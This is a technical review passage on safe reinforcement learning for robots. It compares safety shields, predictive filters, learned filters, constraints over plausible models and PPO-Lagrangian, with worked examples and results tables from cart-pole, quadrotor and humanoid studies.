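The predictions also have to be close to normally distributed. Goodall and Belardinelli tested this by sampling 5,000 paths for each of several tasks. The cart-pole predictions passed for most of the steps they list. In the obstacle tasks, the predictions failed a test for skewness at every step from the twelfth to the twentieth. With so many samples, a test can detect very slight skewness, so the effect on safety may be small. But a risk of one in 100,000 depends on the extreme tail of the distribution, where a normal approximation is least reliable.

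### Benchmarks of the recovery shield

The experiments covered ten simulated tasks, with five runs of each. The table compares the average return after training with the returns of two earlier shields that had access to the true dynamics. One uses a fixed backup policy, and the other is the planned recovery method of Banerjee and colleagues.

| Task | Learned dynamics | Known dynamics, fixed backup | Known dynamics, planned recovery |
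|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, balancing | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Cart-pole, reaching a target speed | 30.7 | 43.2 | 65.1 |
| Underpowered car on a hill | 91.3 | 85.1 | 81.2 |
| One obstacle | 32.2 | 8.3 | 32.7 |
| One obstacle, harder position | 22.9 | −1.8 | 20.2 |
| Obstacle and boundary | 4.7 | −0.7 | 4.3 |
| Two obstacles | 15.5 | −1.1 | 11.3 |
| Road with speed limit, one dimension | 23.0 | 22.7 | 22.8 |
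| Road with speed limit, two dimensions | 23.9 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| One-legged hopping robot | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

None of the methods in the table had a violation in these final tests. The shield with learned dynamics generally did about as well as planned recovery with the true dynamics, even though its tasks included disturbances and sensor noise that the researchers removed for the other two methods. Many of the differences are too small to matter with only five runs. For example, the standard errors in the task with the harder obstacle were 5.8 for the learned shield and 13.9 for planned recovery.

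These safety figures are from the end of training. Violations occurred early on because the Gaussian processes were not yet well calibrated, and the published algorithm starts with a dataset of random experience. On a real robot, an engineer could instead collect the first data with the backup policy, which keeps the robot in the invariant set regardless of what the Gaussian process predicts. However, this data would cover only a small range of states and actions.

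The backup policies also depended on knowledge that the learner did not have. The researchers derived the cart-pole controller from the simulator's equations, and the hopping robot's controller from measurements of how its simulator responded to small changes. An engineer with a real robot and no good model would find this step much harder.

The hopping robot's backup policy was so weak that the shield intervened at every step. The robot has 11 state variables, and the backup policy, a linear controller, could keep it upright only very close to one standing position. This made the invariant set so small that the shield classified nearly every state outside it as unrecoverable. The robot received the full 1,000 points for staying upright over 1,000 steps, but the learned policy never controlled it. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that complex robots may need richer or learned backup controllers.

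### Tubes around an ensemble's predictions

*Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, by Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024), presents a method that requires less work from the engineer. It needs a dataset recorded while a safe controller was running the robot, rather than a backup policy and an invariant set. A factory might already have such recordings from an existing controller, even if nobody has its equations.

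The method trains an ensemble of neural networks on these data and uses it in a predictive safety filter. To allow for model error, the filter surrounds its planned path with a tube and keeps the whole tube within the constraints.

A tube doesn't have to keep widening along the plan if a feedback controller steers the robot back toward the planned path. At the edge of the tube, the controller must remove at least as much deviation per step as the model error can add, which is the same condition as for the invariant ball of Bastani and colleagues. The tube's radius is therefore proportional to the largest model error, so the filter depends on a good estimate of that error.

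In simulation, the method had significantly fewer violations than comparable reinforcement learning methods. It aims to minimize violations but does not prove that there will be none. A dataset from a safe controller, like one from a careful human driver, contains little about the states just before a failure.

### Training the filter inside the model

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) introduces Dyna-SAuR, which learns the safety filter as well as the dynamics. It needs a definition of failure and an initial dataset, but no backup policy or invariant set.

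An ensemble of seven neural networks predicts the next state. If the networks' predictions for an action differ by less than a threshold, the program treats that state and action as certain. During filter training, leaving the certain region counts as a failure, just like falling over. The filter therefore learns to keep the robot where it can avoid failure and where the model is reliable. As new data arrive, the uncertain regions shrink and the filter needs to intervene less often.

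The filter is itself a neural network. For each state, it draws a flat boundary through the space of possible actions and allows only the actions on one side. If the control policy proposes an action on the wrong side, the program replaces it with the nearest allowed one.

For a car with actions from −1 (full braking) to +1 (full acceleration), the network outputs a number u between −1 and +1. Its sign determines which side of the boundary is allowed, and its size determines how much the filter blocks. With u = −0.25, the car may do anything from full braking to half acceleration. With u = −0.75, it must brake at half strength or harder. A single flat boundary makes the robot choose a side in front of an obstacle, as the linear limits in CoRL-MPPI do.

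The program trains the filter by reinforcement learning, entirely on paths simulated in the learned model. The filter gets a reward of 1 for every step that stays safe and certain. Otherwise the run ends with a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is 100 and a run that fails after T steps has a total discounted reward of

Q = (1 − 2γᵀ)/(1 − γ).

Q ranges from −100 for an immediate failure to +100 for no failure. Eisele and colleagues prove that Q also gives a lower bound on the average time to failure. If the estimate of Q is accurate, a value of 50 means that the filter keeps the simulated robot safe and certain for at least 138 steps on average. A small penalty on the size of u discourages the filter from blocking more actions than necessary.

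Most of the simulated runs start from states where the filter has the most to learn. In the cart-pole task, 30% start 10 to 50 steps before an earlier failure, early enough that a better filter might have prevented it. Another 65% start from states in high-reward runs, where unnecessary blocking would lose the most reward.

Each round of learning has four steps:

1. Fit the ensemble to all the data so far.
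2. Train a new filter in the model until its average time to failure stops improving.
3. Train a new control policy behind this filter, using both simulated paths and 40,000 steps in the real environment.
4. Add the new data to the dataset and start the next round.

The rule for ending the second step is weak because it does not require the filter to reach any particular level of safety. If the filter stopped improving while it still failed after 100 steps on average, the robot would use it anyway. There is also no proof that the real robot will be safe. As Eisele and colleagues note, safety carries over from the model only if the model is accurate throughout the certain region.

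They checked this for one cart-pole run by comparing the first five models with the true dynamics on two grids of 81 × 81 states, with 32 actions in each state. Every prediction in the certain region had an error below 0.01. The model was also accurate well outside that region, so the threshold was conservative. This is good evidence that single-step predictions in the certain region are accurate, but small errors can still add up over many steps. The program therefore also cuts off a simulated path once its total uncertainty is too high.

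### Dyna-SAuR on the cart-pole and Walker

The researchers tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated robots, with ten runs each. In the cart-pole task, the cart had to reach a goal at 4.1 on a track that ended at 4.8, while keeping the pole within 0.42 radians (24 degrees) of upright. The cart therefore had to move fast and brake late. No run had more than one failure during training, and Dyna-SAuR achieved a higher return than the other two safe learning methods in the test.

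Walker is a two-legged robot with 17 state variables and 6 actions. It had to walk forward while leaning no more than 0.9 radians and keeping its height between 0.8 and 1.2. The upper height limit requires foresight, because a robot that has jumped too hard cannot correct this in the air. Dyna-SAuR performed about as well as PPO-Lagrangian, which limits violations only on average.

In both tasks, it reduced failures during training by at least two orders of magnitude compared with every other method. One of these methods was the same kind of model-based learner without a filter, which achieved higher returns in both tasks. This comparison suggests that the filter prevented most of the failures but lowered returns somewhat.

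The failure counts exclude the initial data, which took 30,000 steps for the cart-pole and 4 million for Walker. The researchers collected these data without safety constraints, using a controller that could balance the robot but adding noise to its actions and replacing every second action with a random one. They also excluded failures during an equally long warm-up for the two safe learning methods, so the comparison with those is reasonably fair. A real robot could still damage itself while collecting the data.

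For Walker, the initial dataset holds as much data as 100 rounds of learning. At the simulator's usual 125 steps per second, that is nearly nine hours of continuous movement, whereas the Mini Wheelbot learned to race from 11 minutes of driving. Walker needs so much data because the filter approves half of the action space at once, so the model has to be accurate for many combinations of six motor commands in each state. Eisele and colleagues point out that the data could come from any source, including old logs. But the logs would have to include varied actions, and a robot in ordinary use rarely makes random movements.

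In the cart-pole task, the initial data were far from the goal, but the certain region grew until the cart could reach the goal. The region's growth was more limited for Walker. The robot learned a walking gait absent from the initial data, but its return then stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues take this as a sign that the method cannot efficiently expand the certain region when there are many state variables.

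One likely reason is that the method does not reward the robot for reducing uncertainty. The control policy is trained to maximize reward and loses some whenever the filter corrects it, so it has little incentive to approach the edge of the low-uncertainty region unless the task leads there. The researchers suggest active exploration as a remedy. A planner such as MPPI with an exploration bonus could provide this, with the same filter correcting its actions, but they have not tested this combination.

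### Safety under every plausible model

A program can choose a policy for the whole episode, rather than correct single actions, and require the policy to be safe under every model that fits the data. Suppose a car is driving toward a wall at 10 m/s, and its data are consistent with any braking rate from 3.5 to 4.5 m/s². A policy that starts braking 14.3 m from the wall is acceptable because the car stops in time even at 3.5 m/s². As new data rule out the lowest rates, policies that brake later become acceptable.

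*ActSafe*, by As, Sukhija and colleagues (2025), takes this approach. It is pessimistic about the constraints, which must hold under the worst plausible model, and optimistic about exploration, which it directs toward uncertain parts of the dynamics. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), describes ActSafe as exploring first and committing to a policy afterwards. ActSafe has a proof that the final policy will be close to optimal, but the robot may earn little reward early on because it is mainly gathering information.

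For the car, the worst plausible model is the one with the weakest brakes. For most robots, a model is a function of state and action, and no practical algorithm can search all the plausible functions for the worst one. Vignola and colleagues point out that existing methods replace this search with heuristics and so lose the original guarantee. Their method draws a finite number of models from a Gaussian process and requires the policy to satisfy slightly tightened constraints in all of them.

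They also require each episode to collect a minimum amount of information, instead of adding an exploration bonus to the reward, so there is no bonus weight β to tune. If the policy with the highest predicted reward already collects enough, the robot follows it. Otherwise, the program has to find a more informative one.

Both methods limit the expected cost of an episode, which is the weakest of the three aims in the first section. Under that section's example limit of 0.01 expected crashes per episode, a robot that learns for 1,000 episodes may still crash about ten times. However, both methods apply the limit to every episode during learning, while most constrained methods guarantee it only for the finished policy.

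The proof for the sampling method assumes that at least one policy is safe, by some margin, under every model that is plausible at the start, and that there is a known limit on how far the true dynamics can be from the initial model. Under these and some further conditions, Vignola and colleagues prove that every episode stays within its budget with high probability, and that the robot finds a near-optimal policy after a finite number of episodes. They also report safe and efficient exploration in simulation and on real robots.

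### What a finite sample can miss

Suppose the program draws M braking rates and chooses a policy that stops the car at all of them. The policy can still fail if the true rate is lower than every rate in the sample. If the true rate is effectively another draw from the same distribution, each of the M + 1 rates is equally likely to be the lowest, so the true rate is the lowest with probability 1/(M + 1). That probability is about 17% with 5 samples and 1% with 99.

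For a whole function, the true dynamics could be worse than the samples in many different places. Vignola and colleagues therefore require that at least one sampled model be close to the truth everywhere, with an error of no more than ζ. A policy that satisfies tightened constraints in that model will also be safe in reality. To achieve this with probability 1 − δ, the number of samples must be at least

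M = ln δ / ln(1 − p), with p = exp(−n(B²/2 + φ(ζ))).

Here p is a lower bound on the probability that a single sample is close enough, n is the number of state variables, and B bounds how far the true dynamics can be from the initial model. The term φ(ζ) depends on the smoothness of the functions and increases as ζ gets smaller.

With B = 1, φ(ζ) = 2 and δ = 0.05, M is 35 samples for one state variable, about 66,000 for four, and about 32 trillion for twelve. M grows exponentially with the number of state variables because the same sample must be accurate for all of them at once.

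Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound on the number of samples can be large, and report that far fewer are enough in practice. This is plausible, because a sampled model only has to be accurate, or too pessimistic, in the situations that arise under the policy. But if a robot uses fewer samples than the bound requires, the guarantee does not hold and the evidence for its safety is experimental. The same is true of their version for larger problems, which uses an ensemble of neural networks instead of samples from a Gaussian process.

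More samples also don't help if all of them share a wrong assumption, such as that grip always changes gradually along the road.

### Estimating risk from imagined futures

A robot that sees through a camera may not have a short list of numbers describing its state. In *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) use a *world model*, a neural network that compresses observations into an internal state and predicts how that state will change. Before the robot acts, the program simulates many possible futures in this model and calculates the share that contain a safety violation. If the share is too high, a backup policy, also learned, takes over.

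This shield simulates the task policy, whereas Bastani and colleagues simulate the backup policy after the proposed action. It therefore estimates whether the robot will stay safe if it follows its task policy, rather than whether it could still recover. A car whose task policy brakes late may fail this check even though braking now would prevent a crash. Like a planner with a short horizon, the shield can also miss an unavoidable crash that would happen just after its simulations end.

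The probabilistic bound has to cover errors from sampling and from the model. For the sampling error, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality shows that m simulated futures estimate the risk to within ±e with probability at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2e²).

With δ = 0.05, estimating the risk to within ±5 percentage points takes 738 simulated futures, and ±1 point takes about 18,400. The model may also be wrong. If its probability for any set of next states is off by at most a, the predicted risk over H steps is off by at most Ha. With a = 0.1% and H = 30, this adds up to 3 percentage points to the error. If none of 738 simulated futures contained a violation, this calculation would guarantee only that the true risk was below 8%.

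More simulation reduces only the sampling error. The model error depends on the data, and nobody can measure this error directly for a world model trained on images. An engineer can therefore use the bound to work out how accurate the model would have to be, but not to check whether a particular model is that accurate.

The shield outperformed other safety-aware methods on a set of Atari games. A later version extended it to continuous actions and to Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. Goodall and Belardinelli note in their later work on recovery-based shielding that shields based on world models often lack strict guarantees. But these shields don't need a hand-built backup policy or a formula for the dynamics, and they can work from images, for which computing an invariant set would be extremely difficult.

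## How does a shield change what the robot learns?

A shield changes some of the robot's actions, so it changes the data the program learns from. This affects a dynamics model and a learned policy differently.

### Which action belongs in the dataset

The car is again 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s. The planner proposes accelerating at 2 m/s², the shield changes this to 0, and the car's speed stays the same. To fit the dynamics model, the program has to store this result with 0, the action the car executed. If it stored +2 instead, the step would count as evidence that the accelerator does nothing. With equal numbers of corrected and uncorrected steps, the model would predict half the true acceleration.

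This mistake can also make the shield unsafe. If the planner keeps proposing +2, the shield soon makes the car brake at about 2.5 m/s². If that step were recorded with the proposed +2 as its action, the model would learn that pressing the accelerator near the wall slows the car down. A shield that uses the same model would then allow +2, and the car would speed up toward the wall.

The program should store the command the shield sends, even if worn brakes deliver less braking than commanded, because the model has to learn that difference. The action proposed to the shield is worth recording separately, because its distance from the command sent shows how strongly the shield intervened.

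### Which action gets the credit

Many robots learn a policy instead of planning with MPPI, and the program must then credit each reward to an action. Suppose the policy proposes an acceleration of +2, the shield executes 0 instead, and the step earns a reward of 1. The program can credit either action, because executing 0 keeps the car's speed constant, and proposing +2 to the car with its shield has the same effect.

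The choice depends partly on the learning algorithm, as Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, explain. *On-policy* algorithms learn only from actions that the current policy chose, so they have to store the proposal. *Off-policy* algorithms can learn from any controller's actions, so they can store the executed action and treat the shield as an expert to imitate. (The planned-recovery method of Banerjee and colleagues stores both, with a large negative reward for the rejected proposal.)

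Crediting the reward to the proposed action causes a problem when the shield projects each unsafe action onto the nearest allowed one. If the car may only brake or coast, proposals of +1, +2 and +5 all become 0 and earn the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing*. If the best action is to brake gently at −1, the reward gives a policy that proposes +5 no signal that +1 would be closer.

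They compare two ways to train a policy with such a shield. In the first, the shield is part of the environment. A second network, the *critic*, estimates the future reward of each proposal, and the program adjusts the policy to raise this estimate. A perfect critic would give all proposals above 0 the same value, so the program would have no direction in which to adjust the policy. Real critics make errors, which may leave enough of a slope for the policy to improve.

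In the second, the shield is part of the policy. The critic receives only executed actions, and the program calculates how a small change in the proposal would change the executed action. For any proposal above 0, the executed action would not change at all, so the learning signal disappears even if the critic is imperfect.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same under both approaches. The training updates are also identical for algorithms that draw random actions and estimate the value of states rather than actions. The two approaches differ for deterministic policies, which always propose the same action in the same state.

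The usual remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. With a weight of 1, the penalty is 25 for proposing +5 but only 1 for proposing +1, which pushes the policy toward the allowed actions.

If the shield is part of the policy, the program can add the squared distance to the policy's training objective. That moves the proposal only as far as 0, where the distance vanishes. Markgraf and colleagues therefore train another critic to predict all future corrections. With this critic, the policy can learn to propose an action well inside the allowed set if an action at the edge would lead to corrections later.

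They tested these options in simulations of a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and a building's energy system. For deterministic policies without any remedy, making the shield part of the environment was clearly better in every task except the pendulum. Several runs with the shield inside the policy failed to converge. With the remedies, at least one version with the shield inside the policy always matched or beat the penalised alternative, but training took 3 to 12 times as long. These results use the best of four penalty weights for each task, so an engineer who tries only one weight might see less benefit. In the navigation task, where the best route passes close to obstacles, the remedies slightly reduced the return of the random policies.

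If a robot has a good shield, it therefore seems sensible to start by treating the shield as part of the environment and penalising corrections. MPPI has no policy gradient for the shield to remove, but it also doesn't learn from corrections. It will keep proposing +2 unless its simulations include the shield or its cost function penalises corrections.

### Data that the shield keeps out

A shield also determines where the robot collects data, which can be useful. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) found that a robot choosing random actions in a simulated maze with traps crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield, the robot still chose at random but reached the exit in about 47 steps. The shield therefore gave it early experience of success instead of data made up mostly of crashes.

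But a shield that is too strict may keep the robot from collecting the data that would show it is too strict. This doesn't happen when a shield underestimates the car's brakes, because every stop it forces also measures them. If a shield closes a corridor because the floor might be slippery, however, the robot never drives there and never measures the grip. Dyna-SAuR's uncertain regions pose the same problem, since they shrink only with new data.

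The data near a limit may also lack variety. Suppose the shield always commands −5 m/s² close to the wall and the program always measures −4 m/s². Weak brakes would explain this, but so would good brakes on a floor that slopes toward the wall and adds 1 m/s². A coasting car would have no acceleration if the brakes were weak and the floor flat, but would accelerate at 1 m/s² on the slope. More stops at −5 m/s² will not distinguish the two explanations. A stop at −3 m/s² would, because the car would decelerate at 2.4 m/s² with weak brakes and 2 m/s² on the slope. The shield can allow this test further from the wall, provided the floor has the same slope there.

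A shield need not reduce the final reward. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) argues that learning with a sufficiently permissive shield reaches the same long-run performance as learning without one. In its experiments, shielded training did as well as unconstrained training, or better. It is hard to make a shield permissive enough when the model is learned, because a cautious shield blocks actions the robot has hardly tried as well as those the data show to be dangerous.

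### Learning the probabilities behind the shield

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in five small simulated environments. Their program is given the states each action can lead to, but not how likely each one is. It counts transitions while learning a policy by *Q-learning*, which estimates the future reward of every action in every state.

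Every 1,000 episodes, the program turns these counts into a range of possible probabilities for each transition and computes a new shield with a model checker. The standard version assumes the worst probabilities in each range. It allows an action if the robot could then stay safe for the next 100 steps with at least 95% probability. If no action qualifies, it allows the safest one and any other within one percentage point of it.

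The exploration rule is designed to bypass the shield. At each step, the program has a 5% chance of picking a random action from the full set, including those the shield would block. A 100-step episode therefore contains five unchecked choices on average. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but a single unchecked choice could make a physical robot crash.

The researchers repeated each experiment 100 times. In most environments, the adaptive shield allowed about as many violations during training as a shield that knew the true probabilities. Learning without a shield was generally less safe, even with a strong penalty for violations.

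The clearest trade-off came from a task that rewarded the robot for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it. The final policies had these average rewards and risks of an unsafe episode:

| Shield during learning | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Adaptive | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| True probabilities known | 19.86 | 4.5% |

The adaptive shield was about as safe as the shield with the true probabilities, but the robot earned less than half as much reward because the adaptive shield lacked that information. In another environment, the robot had to choose between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a small risk at every step. Without a shield, it took the risky road and had a 40.1% chance of a violation. The adaptive shield made it take the safe road, and the reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

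The adaptive shield's 95% threshold did not limit the risk of a whole episode. In a task where an aircraft had to avoid another plane, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes. The shield does not account for risks the robot has already taken, and in this task it mostly had to fall back on the safest available actions. Brorholt and colleagues also found that pessimism about unfamiliar states could make the aircraft less safe. Routes it had often flown had narrower probability ranges and so looked safer, and the shield kept it on them even when a safer route might have existed.

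To test whether unshielded exploration helped, the researchers also ran a version that chose its random actions only from those the shield allowed. In some environments, this made no significant difference to the reward because the first route the robot found was good enough. In the gravity task and one other, the restriction kept the robot from finding better routes. Exploring beyond the shield can help, but this experiment does not show that a robot has to give up safety checks to get that benefit. The researchers suggest steering exploration toward rarely tried states and actions instead of choosing uniformly at random. On a physical robot, an engineer could combine this with a backup policy that checks every exploratory action.

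Updating the shield more often did not reliably help either. With updates every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000, the reward fell from 8.27 to −2.32 in the gravity task but rose from 57.05 to 78.71 in a task with sinkholes. The fall may have happened because the first shield has no data. If every action looks equally dangerous, the fallback rule may allow nearly all of them, so an early update can end a period of fairly free exploration.

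### How a policy comes to depend on its shield

If a policy earns the same reward for proposing an acceleration of +5 as for proposing 0, the reward doesn't teach it to stop accelerating. A car could learn to drive at full throttle and rely on the shield for all its braking, in which case it would perform well only while the shield was on.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured this dependence with a simulated Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, that had to follow a figure-eight. The figure-eight extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so following it exactly would have violated the safety limits. They combined three changes to ordinary training: a predictive safety filter corrected every action, the reward included a penalty for corrections, and each episode began in a state from which the filter could find a safe continuation.

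They then tested the policies with and without the shield. The highest possible return was 250.

| Training | Return with shield | Return without shield | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No shield, best violation penalty | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Shield, correction penalty 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Shield, correction penalty 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
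| Shield, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Shield, correction penalty 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

With a penalty weight of 1, the policy had the highest return behind the shield but lost about 85% of it without the shield. A weight of 10 gave equal average returns with and without the shield, though the results without it varied widely. The largest weight made the policy less dependent on the shield but lowered its return. All the policies, including those with high returns, violated constraints when they flew without the shield. The policies trained without a shield scored higher when tested without one, partly because they could follow the path outside the permitted area.

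The shield almost eliminated violations during training. The remaining 0.22% occurred because the researchers let the filter exceed the state limits, with a penalty, when it could find no other solution. Training with all three changes also needed 2.5 times fewer steps to reach a return of 200, but each step took about five times as long to compute.

The researchers also trained policies in simulation and flew them on a real Crazyflie. With the shield active, a policy trained with it averaged a return of 316 out of 375 over five flights. The policy trained with neither a shield nor a penalty averaged 264, and one trained with only a violation penalty averaged 312. A penalty alone could therefore produce most of the improvement, but the shield also reduced violations during the simulated training. In these flights, the shield allowed for less than half the largest model error the researchers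 had measured, because they treated the largest errors as outliers. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues recommend keeping the shield after training.

### Can an engineer remove the shield later?

An engineer may still want to remove the shield because it takes too long to compute, blocks too many useful actions, or reacts badly to noisy sensor readings. Two studies trained policies to behave well without it.

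Carr and colleagues used six simulated grid worlds in which the robot could observe only part of its situation. For example, it might not know its exact position or see another robot on patrol. Their shield tracks every state the robot could be in and allows only actions that are safe in all of them. Like the program of Brorholt and colleagues, the shield must be given the possible transitions between states, but not their probabilities.

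In two versions, the robot trained with the shield for 1,000 episodes before the researchers removed it. In one, they switched the shield off suddenly. In the other, they applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0, so the robot sometimes experienced the consequences of actions the shield would have blocked, while the shield still prevented most failures. Training lasted 5,000 episodes. The table shows the number of violations, counting at most one per episode, averaged over the six worlds.

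| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

After the sudden switch-off, nearly half of the remaining training episodes ended in a violation (1,867 of 4,000). Gradual removal led to far fewer violations. This was partly because the shield was still active for some of the learning period, but there were only five violations afterwards, which shows that the policies had learned most of the safe behaviour themselves. The worlds were small and allowed few actions, so a policy had far fewer situations to master than a physical robot would. Carr and colleagues suggest removing a shield mainly when it is too cautious and an occasional violation is unfortunate but not critical.

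Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, train a policy in simulation with a CBF shield and an extra reward term so that it can run without the shield after training. The reward term penalises a proposed action for breaking the CBF condition and for being far from the corrected action.

Suppose a robot is 0.5 m from an obstacle, and the condition limits its speed toward the obstacle to twice the remaining distance, or 1 m/s. If the policy proposes 1.5 m/s, the shield reduces it to 1 m/s. The first part of the reward term is the shortfall, 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The second is exp(−(1.5 − 1)²/σ²) − 1, where σ sets how quickly the penalty grows with the correction. With σ = 0.5, the value used in the navigation task, the second part is about −0.63. The total before weighting is about −1.13. A proposal of 1 m/s or less would incur no penalty.

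They tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles in 1,000 random layouts:

| Training | Successes with shield | Successes without shield |
|---|---|---|
| Neither shield nor reward term | not tested | 51.4% |
| Shield only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Shield and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |

With the shield removed, the policy trained with only the shield did worse than the policy that had never had one, which is strong evidence that it had come to depend on the shield. Combining the shield with the reward term solved most of this problem, but the reward term alone did almost as well (91.9% against 92.7%), and the difference could easily be due to chance. When the researchers added random disturbances during training, the combined method led by more, at 91.7% against 87.6%. The shield's clearer benefit was preventing violations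 during training. Removing it from the combined policy raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%.

The researchers then used the combined method to train a policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. The policy learned entirely in simulation and controlled the 12 joints of the real robot's lower body without a runtime shield. The robot located obstacles with a camera and steered around them even when its velocity command pointed straight at them. It also climbed stairs without seeing them, judging their height from its joints and movement. Indoors, it climbed steps 0.3 m high. With a policy trained without the CBF terms, it caught its feet on these steps and stumbled. Outdoors, it climbed two kinds of concrete stairs with different surfaces and dimensions.

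These tests show that a policy can carry over useful safe behaviour to a complex physical robot. Yang and colleagues don't report how many attempts they made or how many failed, so we can't tell from the tests how reliable that behaviour is. Their proof covers an idealised system that follows the shield's commanded velocities exactly, not the humanoid's full dynamics or a policy running without the shield.

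Without the shield, nothing checks the policy's action when the robot meets a situation it never encountered in training. The rules also become harder to change. Lowering a speed limit near people may require changing one number in a shield, but a policy that has learned the old limit would need retraining. If the robot continues to learn after the engineer removes the shield, a later update can also undo the safe behaviour. These are good reasons to keep the shield on a robot that is still refining its dynamics model on real hardware.

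### Adjusting the strictness during training

The program can adjust an overcautious shield instead of removing it. In *Predictive Safety in Reinforcement Learning From MPC-Guidance to Learned Regulators*, a 2026 University of Bonn thesis, Dawood describes a second learning agent that supervises the shield and changes its constraint parameters while the robot moves. Dawood reports that this reduced how often the solver failed to find an action and avoided the excessive caution typical of fixed shields.

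Some settings are safer to adjust than others. The safety proof for the car's CBF condition still holds if γ changes from step to step within its permitted range, so with an exact model a supervisor could choose any value in that range. However, the margin for model error and the assumed braking rate are based on what is known about the robot. If a supervisor relaxed them just to earn more reward, the guarantee would no longer hold.

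Each change to the shield also gives the policy a slightly different system to control. In three of the environments Brorholt and colleagues used, rewards fell after shield updates and recovered as the policy adapted. Frequent changes could keep a policy from settling, which is less of a problem for MPPI because it makes a new plan at every step.

Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with an optimistic shield to encourage exploration and raising the safety threshold later. This could work in a simulator, but a physical robot would take its greatest risks at the start of training, when it knew least. The usual order, from strict to relaxed, is safer, provided the robot can make informative measurements inside the initial limits.

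## How do the methods compare, and what has been shown on real robots?

Nearly all the planners and shields in the previous sections use some model of the robot, but most research on safe reinforcement learning does not. According to Krasowski and colleagues, most methods make safety part of the training objective, so the program may try any action and learns from experience which ones to avoid.

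### Constrained reinforcement learning

The standard version of this idea is constrained reinforcement learning. The program looks for a policy π that solves

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where R(π) is the average total reward per run, C(π) is the average total cost of violations per run, and d is the budget.

*PPO-Lagrangian* is a common method for this. Its first part, proximal policy optimization (PPO), improves a neural network policy in small steps and discourages any step from changing the policy too much. The second part turns the budget into a price. The program trains the policy to maximise R(π) − λC(π), where the multiplier λ is the price of one unit of violation cost. After each batch of runs it updates the price:

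λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d)).

The step size η sets how fast the penalty for violations changes. The penalty rises when the robot exceeds its budget and falls when the robot stays below it.

Suppose a car can drive in two ways. Fast driving earns 10 points per run and crashes in 20% of runs, while careful driving earns 8 points and crashes in 1%. The budget is 0.05 crashes per run. Careful driving scores better only when the crash penalty λ is above 2/0.19 ≈ 10.5. If λ starts at 0 and the step size η is 5, each batch of fast driving raises λ by 5 × (0.2 − 0.05) = 0.75, so λ passes 10.5 after 15 batches. With 20 runs per batch, the car will have crashed about 60 times by then.

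A larger step size shortens this period but makes the Lagrange multiplier unstable. With η = 50, the multiplier reaches 15 after only two batches. Each careful batch then lowers it by 2, and after three of them the car goes back to driving fast. In the long run, this car meets its budget by driving fast in about a fifth of its runs. A real policy has more than two options and can settle somewhere in between. Still, Elnagdi (2026), in the Bonn thesis *Predictive Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, calls unstable training a common problem with Lagrangian methods. One remedy is to set the multiplier with a PID controller, which responds to the size of an excess, how long it has lasted and how quickly it is changing.

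Starting with a high penalty would not prevent the early crashes either, because an untrained policy usually learns which actions lead to a crash by crashing. Crashes do little harm in simulation, and the method needs neither a dynamics model nor a backup policy. Krasowski and colleagues see high potential for such methods where unsafe actions do no major damage. Those cases could include tasks that risk minor wear on real hardware, but not tasks that risk collisions with people, because the robot meets its safety limit only on average and only late in training.

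### The main families

The table compares constrained reinforcement learning with the other approaches. The last two columns describe tests in the named studies, and larger tests may exist.

| Family | Knowledge needed in advance | Where safety is enforced | Type of guarantee | Computation per action | Largest system tested | Hardware evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI with a shield | Rough dynamics model, barrier function, usually some safe data | On each planned action, sometimes also on the simulated paths | Probability per episode under assumed noise, or a long-run limit on margin misses | Hundreds of simulated paths and a small optimisation | Simulated quadrotor | Model cars with fixed dynamics models |
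| Backup-policy and predictive shields | Dynamics model; for a proof, also an invariant set and often a backup policy | On each action, by simulating or searching for a safe continuation | No violations if the model is exact, or a probability if there is noise | One simulated recovery, or a search over many | Four-legged robot with 12 joints | Small quadrotor, wheeled robots and a four-legged robot, mostly with finished policies |
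| Learned filters | Definition of failure, and a simulator or data that may include failures | On each action, by a neural network | Usually none for the real robot | A few network evaluations | Humanoid with 29 joints | Demonstrations without safety statistics |
| Constraints over plausible models | Assumptions about the dynamics, and a policy that is safe from the start | In the choice of a plan or policy | High probability, often of staying within a cost budget | Mostly between episodes, though some versions plan at every step | Cart-pole with a full guarantee, larger robots with approximations | Exploration on real robots |
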